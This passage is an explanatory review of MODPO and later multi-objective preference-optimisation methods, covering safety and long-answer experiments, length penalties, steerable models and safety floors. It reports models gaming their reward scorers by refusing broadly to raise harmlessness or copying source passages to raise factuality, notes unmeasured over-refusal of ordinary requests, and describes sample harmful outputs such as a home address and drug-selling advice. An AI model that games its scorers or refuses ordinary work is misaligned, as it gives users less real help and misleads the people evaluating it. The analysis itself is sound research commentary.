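They tested whether separate labels are worth the effort by training one model on separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores and another on a single ranking that blended the two. GPT-4 compared both with the original Alpaca-7B. The model trained on separate scores won 86% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness, and the one trained on the blended ranking won 65% and 69%. The two models also used different versions of PPO, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

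### Simulated and human preferences

Zhou and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. They trained models with six helpfulness weights from 0 to 1, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 and, for tighter restraint, to 0.5.

The first experiment simulated the annotators with two scoring models that Ji and colleagues had released, one for helpfulness and one for harm, both trained on the whole of BeaverTails. Zhou and colleagues treated these scorers as the ground truth. They used them to relabel the 10,000 examples, trained on the new labels, and scored the resulting models with the same two scorers. This is a clean test of how well each method optimises a known target, but it cannot reveal faults in the target, because any fault in the scorers affects both the labels and the final scores. Similar scorers that Ji and colleagues trained on an earlier, smaller release of BeaverTails predicted only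 78% of held-out helpfulness preferences and 74% of harmlessness preferences.

The second experiment used the human labels. Language models compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, rating answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 judged harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an older GPT-3.5 model, for helpfulness because judging the helpfulness of answers to red-team prompts violated GPT-4's content policy. They instructed the helpfulness judge to disregard harm. They list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

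### How the methods compared

Each method produces one or more models for each weighting, which can be plotted by helpfulness and harmlessness. One method clearly beats another if, for every model on the other's front, it has a model that is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. A method might also gain reward by moving much further from the starting model, so Zhou and colleagues plotted each reward against KL divergence for MODPO and MORLHF.

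The researchers evaluated models every tenth of an epoch (a full pass through the training data) and plotted only the results on a front. A run of three epochs could therefore supply up to 30 candidates for each weighting. This selection helps every method, but a developer who must choose a stopping point in advance would probably get somewhat worse results than the plots show.

Besides MORLHF, the safety experiments included three simpler baselines:

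- Best-of-N chooses among the starting model's answers by learned reward.
- "DPO soups" trains one model on each objective with DPO, then averages the two models' parameters in proportion to the preference weights. Two training runs are enough for any number of weightings.
- DPO with weighted losses trains a single model on both datasets at once and multiplies each dataset's loss by its preference weight.

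To make best-of-N comparable with MODPO, Zhou and colleagues chose $N$ so that best-of-N's KL divergence from the starting model, calculated as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, roughly matched MODPO's average. At $\beta = 0.5$ the match was $N = 64$, a divergence of about 3.2. At $\beta = 0.1$ the MODPO models had moved too far from the starting model for a match to be practical. Best-of-N's divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$, and reaching 10 would take about 60,000 samples per question. The researchers used 128, the most they could manage, which put best-of-N at a disadvantage in the $\beta = 0.1$ comparison.

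In the simulated setting, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of $\beta$. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while MORLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness. At $\beta = 0.1$ the two methods used KL divergence equally efficiently. At $\beta = 0.5$ MODPO had a clearer lead in reward but moved a little further from the starting model. In theory, both methods have the same best model for the same $\beta$ and weights, so a difference in both reward and distance suggests that at least one of them had not reached it. Part of MODPO's lead at $\beta = 0.5$ may reflect a different balance between reward and distance.

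With human labels, tested only at $\beta = 0.1$, the win rates formed a similar front, and MODPO again had a better front than MORLHF. The human-label result matters because the simulated labels came from scoring models and may have been easier to learn than human choices.

MODPO also beat DPO soups and weighted losses at both values of $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weighted losses did worse partly because the model had to learn from two noisy datasets at once. There is also a mathematical reason. Suppose both datasets contain the same pair of answers, and let $p_{\text{help}}$ and $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the probabilities that annotators prefer the first answer on each criterion. Setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives

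$$\sigma(s) = w\,p_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{harm}}$$

where $s$ is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Weighted losses average the probabilities, whereas MODPO averages the rewards. Take an answer that is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 3 on harmlessness. At equal weights, MODPO aims for a gap of $-1$. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.05, which average to 0.39, so weighted losses aim for a gap of only $-0.45$. If the answer were worse by 10 on harmlessness, MODPO's target would fall to $-4.5$, but the other target would only reach $-0.55$. Once nearly all annotators agree that an answer is harmful, further harm hardly changes the result of weighted losses.

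### Refusal and the measurement of harmlessness

Zhou and colleagues suggest that MORLHF may have led on harmlessness because a model can be harmless by refusing to reply. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce a good answer before it can learn to favour it. Refusals are easy to find because almost the same sentence works for every red-team prompt, while helpful answers differ from question to question and take more exploration. This explanation is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not report how often each model refused, which would have tested it directly.

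If they are right, some of the harmlessness score measures a tendency to refuse. The BeaverTails guidelines partly correct for this by ranking useful guidance above a bare refusal, but they still rank a bare refusal above every unsafe answer. The GPT-4 judge's instructions covered prejudice, legality, pornography, insults and privacy, but included no preference for guidance. In one published judgement, on a request for a homemade explosive, GPT-4 gave 10 out of 10 to an answer that refused and warned the user that the attempt would be illegal and unsafe, so a safer or more constructive reply could not have scored higher.

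A model that refuses too often should get a low helpfulness score, since refusing does not address the question. On red-team prompts, though, being helpful often means complying with a harmful request. A model at the helpful end of the Pareto front may have become better at giving out private addresses but no better at answering everyday questions.

The automatic judge also seems to have scored helpfulness differently from the annotators. In another published example, a user wanted to beat up a classmate running against him for class president. The judge gave 3 to a short suggestion that he find a better strategy, and 7 to an answer that proposed peaceful alternatives. Its explanation for the higher score partly cited the second answer's warning about consequences. Annotators following the BeaverTails guidelines would have given the warning no credit because it did not help the user do what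 he wanted.

Because all the safety prompts were red-team prompts, the experiments did not measure needless refusal of ordinary requests. A very cautious model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, for instance, and its scores would not drop. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training with direct preference methods, cites two benchmarks for this problem, XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024). Adding such a benchmark as a third axis would show how much of a gain in harmlessness came from refusing too often.

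In one sample exchange, a user asked for the home address of the Secretary of State. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model named Mike Pompeo and gave what it presented as his home address. With a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness, it gave a harmless answer, an office address in Sacramento, apparently that of California's Secretary of State. At 0.1 it declined to answer.

It did worse when a user asked how to sell drugs. At 0.4, the answer began with a refusal because this was illegal, but then gave advice on researching the local market and methods of sale. Zhou and colleagues call this answer harmful. An intermediate weight can thus produce an answer that sounds like a refusal but still helps with the request, so counting refusal phrases would not reliably measure safety either.

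### Training cost

MODPO used 4.0 GPU hours per model on the safety task, 71% fewer than MORLHF's 13.8. On long answers, it used 72% fewer.

These figures exclude training the margin reward model, which developers can train once and reuse for every weighting. In the safety experiments, it also served as the model for a helpfulness weight of zero. If training it took about as long as a MODPO run, the whole six-model front took roughly 24 GPU hours, compared with about 83 for MORLHF, plus the time to train MORLHF's two reward models.

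A developer who wants only one weighting gains less, because training the margin model and the final model would together take about 8 GPU hours. DPO soups takes about as many GPU hours for an entire front, so it still uses the least compute to offer many weightings, although its models performed worse in these tests.

### Long answers and several objectives

The second task used QA-Feedback, a dataset Wu and colleagues released in 2023. Its questions come with Wikipedia passages, and annotators compared pairs of answers and marked individual errors in them. Zhou and colleagues paired overall human preference with relevance, factuality or completeness, one at a time. They gave overall preference a weight of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1, and set $\beta$ to 0.5.

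MODPO beat MORLHF in all three pairings at similar KL divergence. The gap was larger for relevance and factuality, where the reward models give each clause only $+1$ or $-1$, than for completeness, which has a continuous score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that combining these abrupt scores with the continuous preference score made reinforcement learning noisier.

The evaluation used the same reward models that had guided the training. Zhou and colleagues therefore left best-of-N out of the main comparison, since it would be unfair to pick the answer with the highest score and then report that score. The problem is milder for the other methods. MODPO and MORLHF both used the relevance, factuality and completeness scorers in training, so the results measure how well they raised those scores, and the answers may not have improved as much. On overall preference, MORLHF had an advantage because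 it trained on a preference reward model, while MODPO learned directly from the human labels. This makes MODPO's result on that objective more convincing.

Some of the sample answers did improve. When asked who plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, the model trained only on overall preference gave a plot summary that never connected Patrick with an actor. With most of the weight on relevance, the model's answer named Heath Ledger for the film and Ethan Peck for the television series.

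In a less encouraging example, a user asked how many Indian states were under the Congress party. The preference-only model answered 28, and the model with a weight of 0.9 on factuality answered 29 states and 7 union territories. Both answers are wrong, although Zhou and colleagues present the second as a reduction in invented facts. The second model repeated the accompanying passage's totals for all of India. The passage put the alliance led by Congress in power in only 3 states and 1 union territory.

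Models with a high weight on factuality or completeness also sometimes copied the passages word for word. When asked when Toronto hosted baseball's All-Star Game, the model with a weight of 0.9 on factuality reproduced almost the entire passage, including the final score and the pitchers' names, and stopped mid-sentence. The preference-only model also copied, but stopped after a few sentences. Copying avoids invented facts and leaves little out, so, like refusal in the safety task, it is an easy way to raise the scores without making the answer more useful.

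In the test with three objectives, Zhou and colleagues first combined relevance, factuality and completeness, using weights in steps of one third. Copying could improve factuality and completeness together, which might reduce the problem to two objectives in practice, so they ran a second version with overall preference in place of completeness. MODPO's front was better than MORLHF's in both versions, and by a large margin in the second.

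These results suggest that MODPO can handle a third objective, but Zhou and colleagues did not test more than three. They also list multi-turn conversations and mathematical reasoning as untested. Multi-turn conversations matter for safety because a user can rephrase a refused request or spread it over several messages, and the single-question experiments do not show how well the weights would work in those cases.

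### Answer length as an objective

The laboratory also used MODPO to control the length of answers. Annotators and automatic judges often prefer longer answers, so a model trained on their choices may become wordy. The summarisation example in Zhou and colleagues' code reproduces experiments from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), by Park, Rafailov and colleagues, who had developed a DPO loss specifically for length. The code's documentation describes the example as a simplified version of the experiments on long answers.

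Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, took this further by training in several rounds. Jie Liu and Zhanhui Zhou, the first authors of both papers, describe the loss as a multi-objective extension of DPO and cite MODPO as a source. In the notation used for MODPO, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

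where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length penalty. This is the MODPO loss with a reward of minus one for each token, once $\beta$ and $\alpha$ absorb the factor $1/w_k$.

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02, which is equivalent to weights of about 0.98 on preference and 0.02 on length. The small length weight still matters because answers can differ by hundreds of tokens. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the number inside the sigmoid starts at $+2$ and training favours that answer only weakly. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the number starts at $-2$ and training favours it about seven times more strongly.

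The researchers started with OpenChat-3.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model. In the first round, they trained it on existing answers without a length penalty, because its answers were still shorter than those of leading models. In each of the next two rounds, the latest model generated two answers to each prompt, a 34-billion-parameter reward model selected the better one, and the model was trained on these choices with the length penalty. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so the KL penalty limited how far the model moved in each round but did not directly limit the total change.

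The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard, with 500 difficult questions, and MT-Bench, with 80, were further checks.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
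|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO, one round | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| DPO, several rounds, no length penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| DPO, three rounds, length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without a length penalty, answers grew to nearly three times the length of GPT-4's by the third round, and some contained meaningless repetition. The raw win rate was the highest in the table but fell 12 points after correction for length. With the penalty, answers stayed about as long as GPT-4 Preview's, and the corrected win rate was higher. Liu and colleagues described the resulting model as the first open one to match GPT-4 Preview on this benchmark.

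Results on the other tests were more mixed. Repeated DPO scored higher with the penalty than without it on both Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, but a single round of DPO had the best Arena-Hard score. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.0% for the starting model to 65.8% after three rounds. The decline came in the second and third rounds, when the penalty was active, but those rounds also introduced answers the model had written itself, so the penalty may not be the cause. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 52.5 to 57.6.

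Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used GPT-4 instead of human judges. They also point out that a long answer may need its length and a short one can still be wordy, so they suggest training a reward model for verbosity itself and using it as the margin in MODPO.

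## What did other researchers change in MODPO, and why?

Other researchers have objected to three features of MODPO. It trains a separate model for every set of preference weights, it needs a reward model for all but one of the objectives, and its weighted sum cannot guarantee a minimum level of safety. Since 2024 they have published several methods that remove one or more of these features. There is limited evidence that these methods outperform MODPO. Several of the papers criticise MODPO without running it, and *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a different algorithm under MODPO's name.

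### One model for all weightings

MODPO offers only the weightings that a developer has already trained, so a user who wants one in between has to use the nearest model or wait for a new training run.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, write the weights into the prompt instead, so that one model can serve every weighting. Most of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind. Each training step of their method, Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), goes as follows:

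1. Draw a random set of weights, rounded to one decimal place, and put them in front of the prompt as text (for instance, helpfulness 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3).
2. Let the current model write two answers to the extended prompt.
3. Score both answers with one reward model per objective, and add up the scores using the weights. The reward models see only the original prompt.
4. Label the answer with the higher total as preferred, and take a DPO step on the pair.

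"Online" means that the model being trained generates the answers. If the model starts to favour bad answers that are missing from a fixed dataset like MODPO's, MO-ODPO can sample those answers and train the model to avoid them. However, MO-ODPO has to generate and score text throughout training, and it needs a reward model for every objective, one more than MODPO.

The labels also discard the size of the gap between two answers. If a compliant answer leads a refusal by 2 points on helpfulness and trails it by 3 on harmlessness, its weighted total is 0.5 points behind at equal weights and 2.5 behind when helpfulness has a weight of 0.1. MODPO would train toward a gap five times larger in the second case, while MO-ODPO uses the same label and the same kind of DPO step in both. The model can still learn to change gradually with the weights, because different pairs switch labels at different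 weights.

Gupta and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared MO-ODPO with four other methods:

- Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of models trained by reinforcement learning on one objective each.
- The same averaging with models trained by online DPO.
- Reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt.
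- Rewards-in-Context, which puts target reward values in the prompt and trains by imitation.

MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of all baselines except the online DPO soups. The soups reached the highest reward on each single objective but gave worse trade-offs between objectives. The same reward models labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so high scores partly reflect how well each method fitted those models. A separate language model, used as a judge, also preferred MO-ODPO's answers to each baseline's.

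Gupta and colleagues did not include MODPO among their baselines. They dismiss it on the grounds that it needs a new model for each weighting, and they cite the Rewards-in-Context paper for MODPO's "limited efficacy".

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as HyperDPO, had already proposed a single model that takes the weights as input. The team, from Stanford and Amazon, had product search in mind, where the right balance between objectives such as relevance and diversity varies by product category. For language models, they turn the weights into a mask on a learned prefix, a set of vectors placed before the prompt. Training uses fixed datasets, and each step draws new weights and minimises the weighted sum of the DPO losses.

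Ren and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues for this weighted sum of DPO losses. However, MODPO combines rewards instead, and the weighted sum was one of the baselines it outperformed. COS-DPO therefore makes that baseline steerable, and probably keeps its weakness of treating extreme harm as only slightly worse than moderate harm.

COS-DPO also lets developers change $\beta$, the strength of the pull towards the reference model, after training. The DPO loss depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model. If $\beta$ grows by a factor $c$ and the log-ratio shrinks by the same factor, the loss stays the same. The best model for the new value is therefore, up to a constant that depends on the prompt,

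$$\log \pi_{c\beta}(y \mid x) = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{c} \log \pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)$$

To go from $\beta = 0.1$ to $\beta = 0.5$, a developer would average the two models' log-probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 on the reference model and 0.2 on the trained model. This is exact only if training has found the optimum.

### Whether a single model follows its weights

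A model may ignore weights that appear in its prompt. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* that the rewards of MO-ODPO's answers under different weights overlapped substantially. The rewards also varied a lot under a single weighting. They attribute this to randomness in the answers the model samples during training.

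MI-EPO adds a second term to the loss. For each answer the model wrote under one set of weights, the term lowers the probability of the same answer under another set, drawn at random. This makes it easier to tell from an answer which weights produced it. The term ignores quality and applies to both answers in a pair, including the one that lost. It could do harm on prompts where the weights should make no difference. For example, the best reply to a harmless recipe request is much the same whether a user puts 30% or 70% of the weight on helpfulness, but the term still trains the model to give different replies.

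On a safety task with Alpaca-7B, MI-EPO raised hypervolume (the size of the region of reward combinations that the front dominates) from MO-ODPO's 1.54 to 2.70. The spread of rewards under a single weighting fell from 0.62 to 0.29. The gains were much smaller for helpfulness and harmlessness with the newer Qwen3-8B, where hypervolume rose from 1.68 to 1.98 and the spread fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

Xie and colleagues may have compared their method, MI-EPO, with an altered version of MO-ODPO. They state that MI-EPO becomes MO-ODPO when the extra term is switched off. Without that term, however, MI-EPO is a weighted sum of losses with a separate label for each objective. Gupta and colleagues' original MO-ODPO gives each pair a single label based on the weighted score. In the example above, at equal weights, one of the separate labels would favor the compliant answer and the other the refusal.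 The labels would cancel, and the model would be trained to prefer neither answer. The original MO-ODPO would label the refusal as preferred.

They did not run MODPO either, although their safety task would have made it easy. That task used the same starting model as MODPO's safety experiments and a dataset of the same size and origin.

The choice of weights during training matters too. MO-ODPO draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a setting that concentrates the draws near equal weights or near the extremes. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) shows that no single setting suits every pair of objectives. Draws near equal weights were good enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but they made the Pareto front collapse for humour and helpfulness. Draws near the extremes restored it. Gupta and colleagues had tuned this setting separately for each of their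 tasks.

Lee and colleagues' alternative, MAESTRO, shifts the distribution during training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst. It trains with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that MODPO was meant to replace. Even so, they report producing a complete steerable model in 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the compute needed to train one model per weighting. This is not directly comparable with MODPO's 4.0 GPU hours, which were for one model on a different setup. But avoiding reinforcement learning seems to matter less for compute once a single run covers the whole front.

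### Training without reward models

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, object that MODPO gives up some of DPO's efficiency by requiring separate reward models. This is fair, but the extra training can be small, and in MODPO's safety experiments it was one additional DPO run. The objection is stronger with many objectives, since each additional one needs its own reward model.

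AMoPO (2025), by Qi Liu, Jingqing Ruan and colleagues, uses neither reward models nor a reference model. According to Vári-Kakas and colleagues, it balances the objectives using measures of the model's confidence in the text it generates. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but it also removes one of the two probabilities in the log-ratio that DPO treats as a reward. The proof that MODPO and MORLHF have the same best models uses that ratio, so it does not apply to AMoPO.

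Vári-Kakas and colleagues at Genentech keep the ordinary DPO loss for each objective and change how training combines the losses. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way. If the gradients for four objectives point in similar directions and the gradient for harmlessness conflicts with them, a step based on the sum of all five may improve the four and make harmlessness worse. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. The conflicting parts cancel, and a small step against what remains lowers every loss. If nothing remains, no small step can improve all the objectives.

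Plain MGDA gives too much weight to objectives with small gradients, which are often the ones that are nearly solved. MGDA-Decoupled therefore divides each gradient by its loss before choosing the coefficients:

$$\min_{c_1, \dots, c_k \ge 0} \left\| \sum_{i} c_i \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i} \right\| \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

An objective with a high loss and a shallow gradient probably needs much more training, so it gets a larger coefficient. The update then applies these coefficients to the original gradients.

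This last step weakens the guarantee. Suppose two objectives have losses of 3 and 1, and their gradients, once divided by the losses, have equal length and point 120 degrees apart. Each objective then gets a coefficient of 0.5. The first objective's original gradient is three times as long as the second's, so it dominates the update and the second objective gets worse. The problem disappears when the losses are about equal. DPO losses all start at $\log 2$, about 0.69, so the problem may seldom arise early in training.

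The experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the highest-rated answer to each prompt. MGDA-Decoupled raised the net win rate (wins minus losses) of Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, by 2.3 points. It was the only method with a statistically significant overall gain on this model. For the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the gain was 4.7 points.

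The advantage over giving all the losses equal weight was consistent but slight. On instruction following with Gemma, for example, the net win rates were 6.6% and 5.9%. Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that their four objectives overlap. They expect larger gains where objectives conflict, but they did not test harmlessness. They left out MODPO because it needs reward models.

MGDA-Decoupled also has no preference weights. It produces one model, whose position on the Pareto front depends on the starting point and the data. This suits a developer who wants some improvement on every objective, but the method cannot replace MODPO for someone who wants to choose between a cautious assistant and a more permissive one.

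### A minimum level of safety

A preference weight works like an exchange rate. It sets how much harmlessness a developer will give up for one point of helpfulness, and at a fixed rate a sufficiently helpful answer can pay for any amount of harm. Suppose there are three possible answers to a dangerous question, with these invented rewards:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at helpfulness weight 0.5 | Total at helpfulness weight 0.4 |
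|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Give safe guidance | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Comply | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

With equal weights, complying has the highest total score. If the developer instead requires a harmlessness score of at least 3 and chooses the most helpful answer that meets it, the model gives safe guidance.

Lowering the helpfulness weight to 0.4 would also fix this case. But on another prompt the harmful answer might score 20 for helpfulness, and its total at that weight would be 7.4, well ahead of the others. The developer would have to lower the weight again, which would make the model more cautious about everything else. The floor of 3 rejects the harmful answer on both prompts.

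*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, builds such floors into training. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective while keeping each of the others above a threshold that the developer can adjust. It learns directly from comparisons and needs no reward scores for individual answers. MOPO measures each objective by the probability that people would prefer an answer to one drawn from a comparison distribution, which makes a threshold easier to interpret than a weight. For instance, a threshold of 0.6 for harmlessness would require the model's answers to be preferred to the comparison answers on harmlessness at least 60% of the time.

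The method also appears in Agnihotri's 2025 dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, which covers reinforcement learning under constraints, such as requiring a robot to finish a task without hitting anything. Agnihotri warns that methods which enforce constraints through penalties often satisfy them poorly or oscillate. Developers therefore still have to measure whether a finished model meets the threshold set in its training objective. Agnihotri tests MOPO on phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and traces a front by changing the harmlessness threshold. In the version of *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues report that models with several billion parameters earned higher rewards than the baselines and dominated the baselines' fronts.

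A floor on average harmlessness also protects less than it appears to in the table. A model that complies 20% of the time and gives safe guidance 80% of the time has an average harmlessness of exactly 3, so it meets the floor. Its average helpfulness is 4.4, compared with 3 for a model that always gives safe guidance, so training would favor it. The floor therefore only limits how often the model complies. If the average is taken over many prompts, harmless answers to recipe questions can offset dangerous answers to other prompts. To rule out harmful answers, the limit has to apply to each answer, or be strict enough that any harmful answer would violate it.

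Average floors and weights are also closely related. Consider the best model for helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty, whose average harmlessness is at least $b$. Attach a price $\lambda$ to each point by which harmlessness falls short. At the right price, the best model is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{harm}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

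where $r_{\text{harm}}$ is the harmlessness reward. This is also the best model for a weighted sum, with a helpfulness weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$, a harmlessness weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and a KL coefficient of $\beta/(1+\lambda)$. In principle, a MODPO developer who happened to pick those values would get the same model. In the example, ignoring the KL penalty, the floor of 3 corresponds to $\lambda = 1.4$ and a helpfulness weight of about 0.42.

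So an average floor mainly saves the developer from guessing the weight. This is still useful, because a developer is more likely to know what level of safety a product needs than to know the right weight, which depends on the scale of the rewards and on what the model can do.

### Can weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front?

Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that a fixed weighted sum cannot reach balanced solutions where the Pareto front bends inwards (is not convex). Ren and colleagues similarly say that weighted sums recover the complete front if it is convex. This limitation counts against MODPO only if the fronts for language models bend inwards.

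In theory, with no limit on what a model can represent, they do not. Take any two models, $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$, and build a third that answers each prompt with $\pi_a$ with probability $\alpha$ and with $\pi_b$ otherwise. Let $J(\pi)$ be the list of a model's average rewards, one for each objective. Then

$$J\big(\alpha \pi_a + (1-\alpha)\pi_b\big) = \alpha J(\pi_a) + (1-\alpha) J(\pi_b)$$

On a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, the mixed model lies on the straight line between the other two. Every point on every such line is therefore achievable, so the achievable points form a convex set. Any point on the outer edge of a convex set has a straight line through it that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the preference weights for which the point is optimal, so every model on the front is best for some weighting.

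Conversely, Lee and colleagues note that the best model for strictly positive weights is always on the Pareto front. If a weight is zero, the best model may not be on the front, because another model may do better on the ignored objective and equally well on the others.

The conclusion still holds with the KL penalty, because mixing two models never makes the penalty larger than the average of their penalties. The penalty also gives each weighting a single best model, which changes smoothly as the weighting changes. Without the penalty, several models can tie. In the three-answer example, every mixture of complying and giving guidance is equally good at a helpfulness weight of 5/12, and a small change in the weight makes the best model jump from one answer to the other.

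The argument concerns average rewards, which can hide what a developer cares about. Suppose safe guidance scored only 2 for harmlessness instead of 4. No weighting would then make it the best answer, because it would lose to refusing at helpfulness weights below 0.5 and to complying at weights above 0.3. A model that refused 70% of the time and complied 30% of the time would have the same average helpfulness and a better average harmlessness of 3.2. But few developers would accept an assistant that sometimes helps with a dangerous request just because it usually refuses. Here a weighted sum does miss a model that people might reasonably want, the one that always gives safe guidance, even though that model is not on the front.

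Real networks can also have fronts that bend inwards, because a network of fixed size can represent only some of the possible distributions over answers, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their outputs. For example, a model might have a single setting that moves it from always refusing, through weak guidance, to always complying. Its rewards would trace a curve below the straight line between the two ends, and no weighting would select the middle. Choosing at random between the two end models for each prompt would give average rewards on that line, but would require storing both models. Larger networks can imitate such mixtures more closely, so the problem should shrink as models grow, but none of these papers measures how much of the front a language model loses.

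A training run may stop before it reaches the best model for its weights, which can look like a gap in the front. Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a toy problem in which two losses share the same minimum. Training with equal weights took 1,201 steps to reach it, and MGDA-Decoupled took 265. Because one solution is best for both objectives, the example involves no trade-off and shows only that a weighted sum can be slow.

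Evenly spaced weights can also leave gaps in the range of behaviours. In the table above, steps of 0.2 with no KL penalty would produce two models that refuse, one that gives guidance and three that comply. The weights that produce moderate behaviour lie between 0.25 and 0.42, so a developer using these steps might wrongly conclude that such behaviour is hard to reach.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues also give an example in which DPO misses large parts of the front. They trained a separate policy on each objective, one on the pairs where the objectives agree, and one on labels from a single weighted combination of the rewards. A single combination yields a single model, so it would miss most of any front. A fair test of weighted sums would train models for many weightings and check whether they still miss parts of the front.

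### How other papers compare with MODPO

*MetaAligner* contains the clearest published comparison that uses MODPO's name. Yang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite other models' answers so that they better meet stated objectives, and compared it with several training methods applied to LLaMA2-Chat-7B. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers to the dataset's reference answers.

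| Method | Average win rate, Anthropic data | Average win rate, UltraFeedback | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 63.8% | 31.4% | 1,892 |
| "MODPO" | 69.0% | 34.1% | 406 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.7% | 31.5% | 247 |
| MetaAligner-7B | 80.8% | 49.8% | 243 |

The appendix on baselines confirms that Yang and colleagues used Controllable DPO, which Guo and colleagues published in 2024, for the second row instead of MODPO. Controllable DPO puts a target value for each objective in the prompt and penalises each answer for its distance from the targets. Yang and colleagues also disclose the substitution in the main text, where they call it a realisation of MODPO, but the table labels it only as MODPO.

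They simplify the algorithm further by setting every target to the highest value in the data and weighting the objectives equally. An answer's distance from each target is then the maximum minus its score, so the summed distances rank answers by total score. The baseline is therefore ordinary DPO with one label per pair, trained on prompts that contain the maximum values and starting from the supervised model in the third row. It has no margin, and its loss does not include the size of the difference on any objective, so a pair with a large safety gap and a tiny helpfulness gap counts the same as a pair with two moderate gaps.

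On the Anthropic data, the scores also had no common scale. The targets, the highest scores in the training data, were 4.19 for harmlessness, 3.03 for helpfulness and 1.58 for humour. If the score ranges followed the same order, harmlessness would have influenced the total most. This might help explain why the baseline won only 64% of comparisons on helpfulness, compared with 75% for the supervised method.

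The table therefore supports the claim that MetaAligner beat DPO trained on summed scores in this setup, but not that MetaAligner is better than MODPO or that MODPO is worse than supervised fine-tuning. The real MODPO algorithm might have scored higher or lower. The 406 GPU hours are for Controllable DPO and the supervised stage on two datasets, not for MODPO.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues used almost the same baseline, built on MetaAligner's public code. They summed each answer's four ratings and trained DPO on the totals, but called the result CDPO, a more accurate name.

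On this evidence, MODPO is a standard reference in research on multiple objectives, though researchers often describe it without testing it. Gupta and colleagues include it in their overview of existing methods but not in their experiments, and Lee and colleagues leave it out of their table of existing methods. This may be partly because researchers want a single steerable model, whereas MODPO trains one model per weighting and so takes a lot of compute to run as a baseline. But a comparison at three or four weightings would be feasible for models of this size, and would show whether the newer methods match a model trained for a single weighting.

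Research citations reveal little about commercial use. Employees of Google, Amazon, Roche and China Telecom contributed to MODPO's successors, which shows that companies have the same problem, but each team built something else. Use of MODPO itself would be hard to detect from outside, because it takes only two extra lines in a DPO program and a company could adopt it without training-library support or a publication. The best-documented reuse is the laboratory's own work on answer length, which applied the margin to a single fixed penalty and didn't need a family of models.

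## How can two small models steer a large one while it writes?

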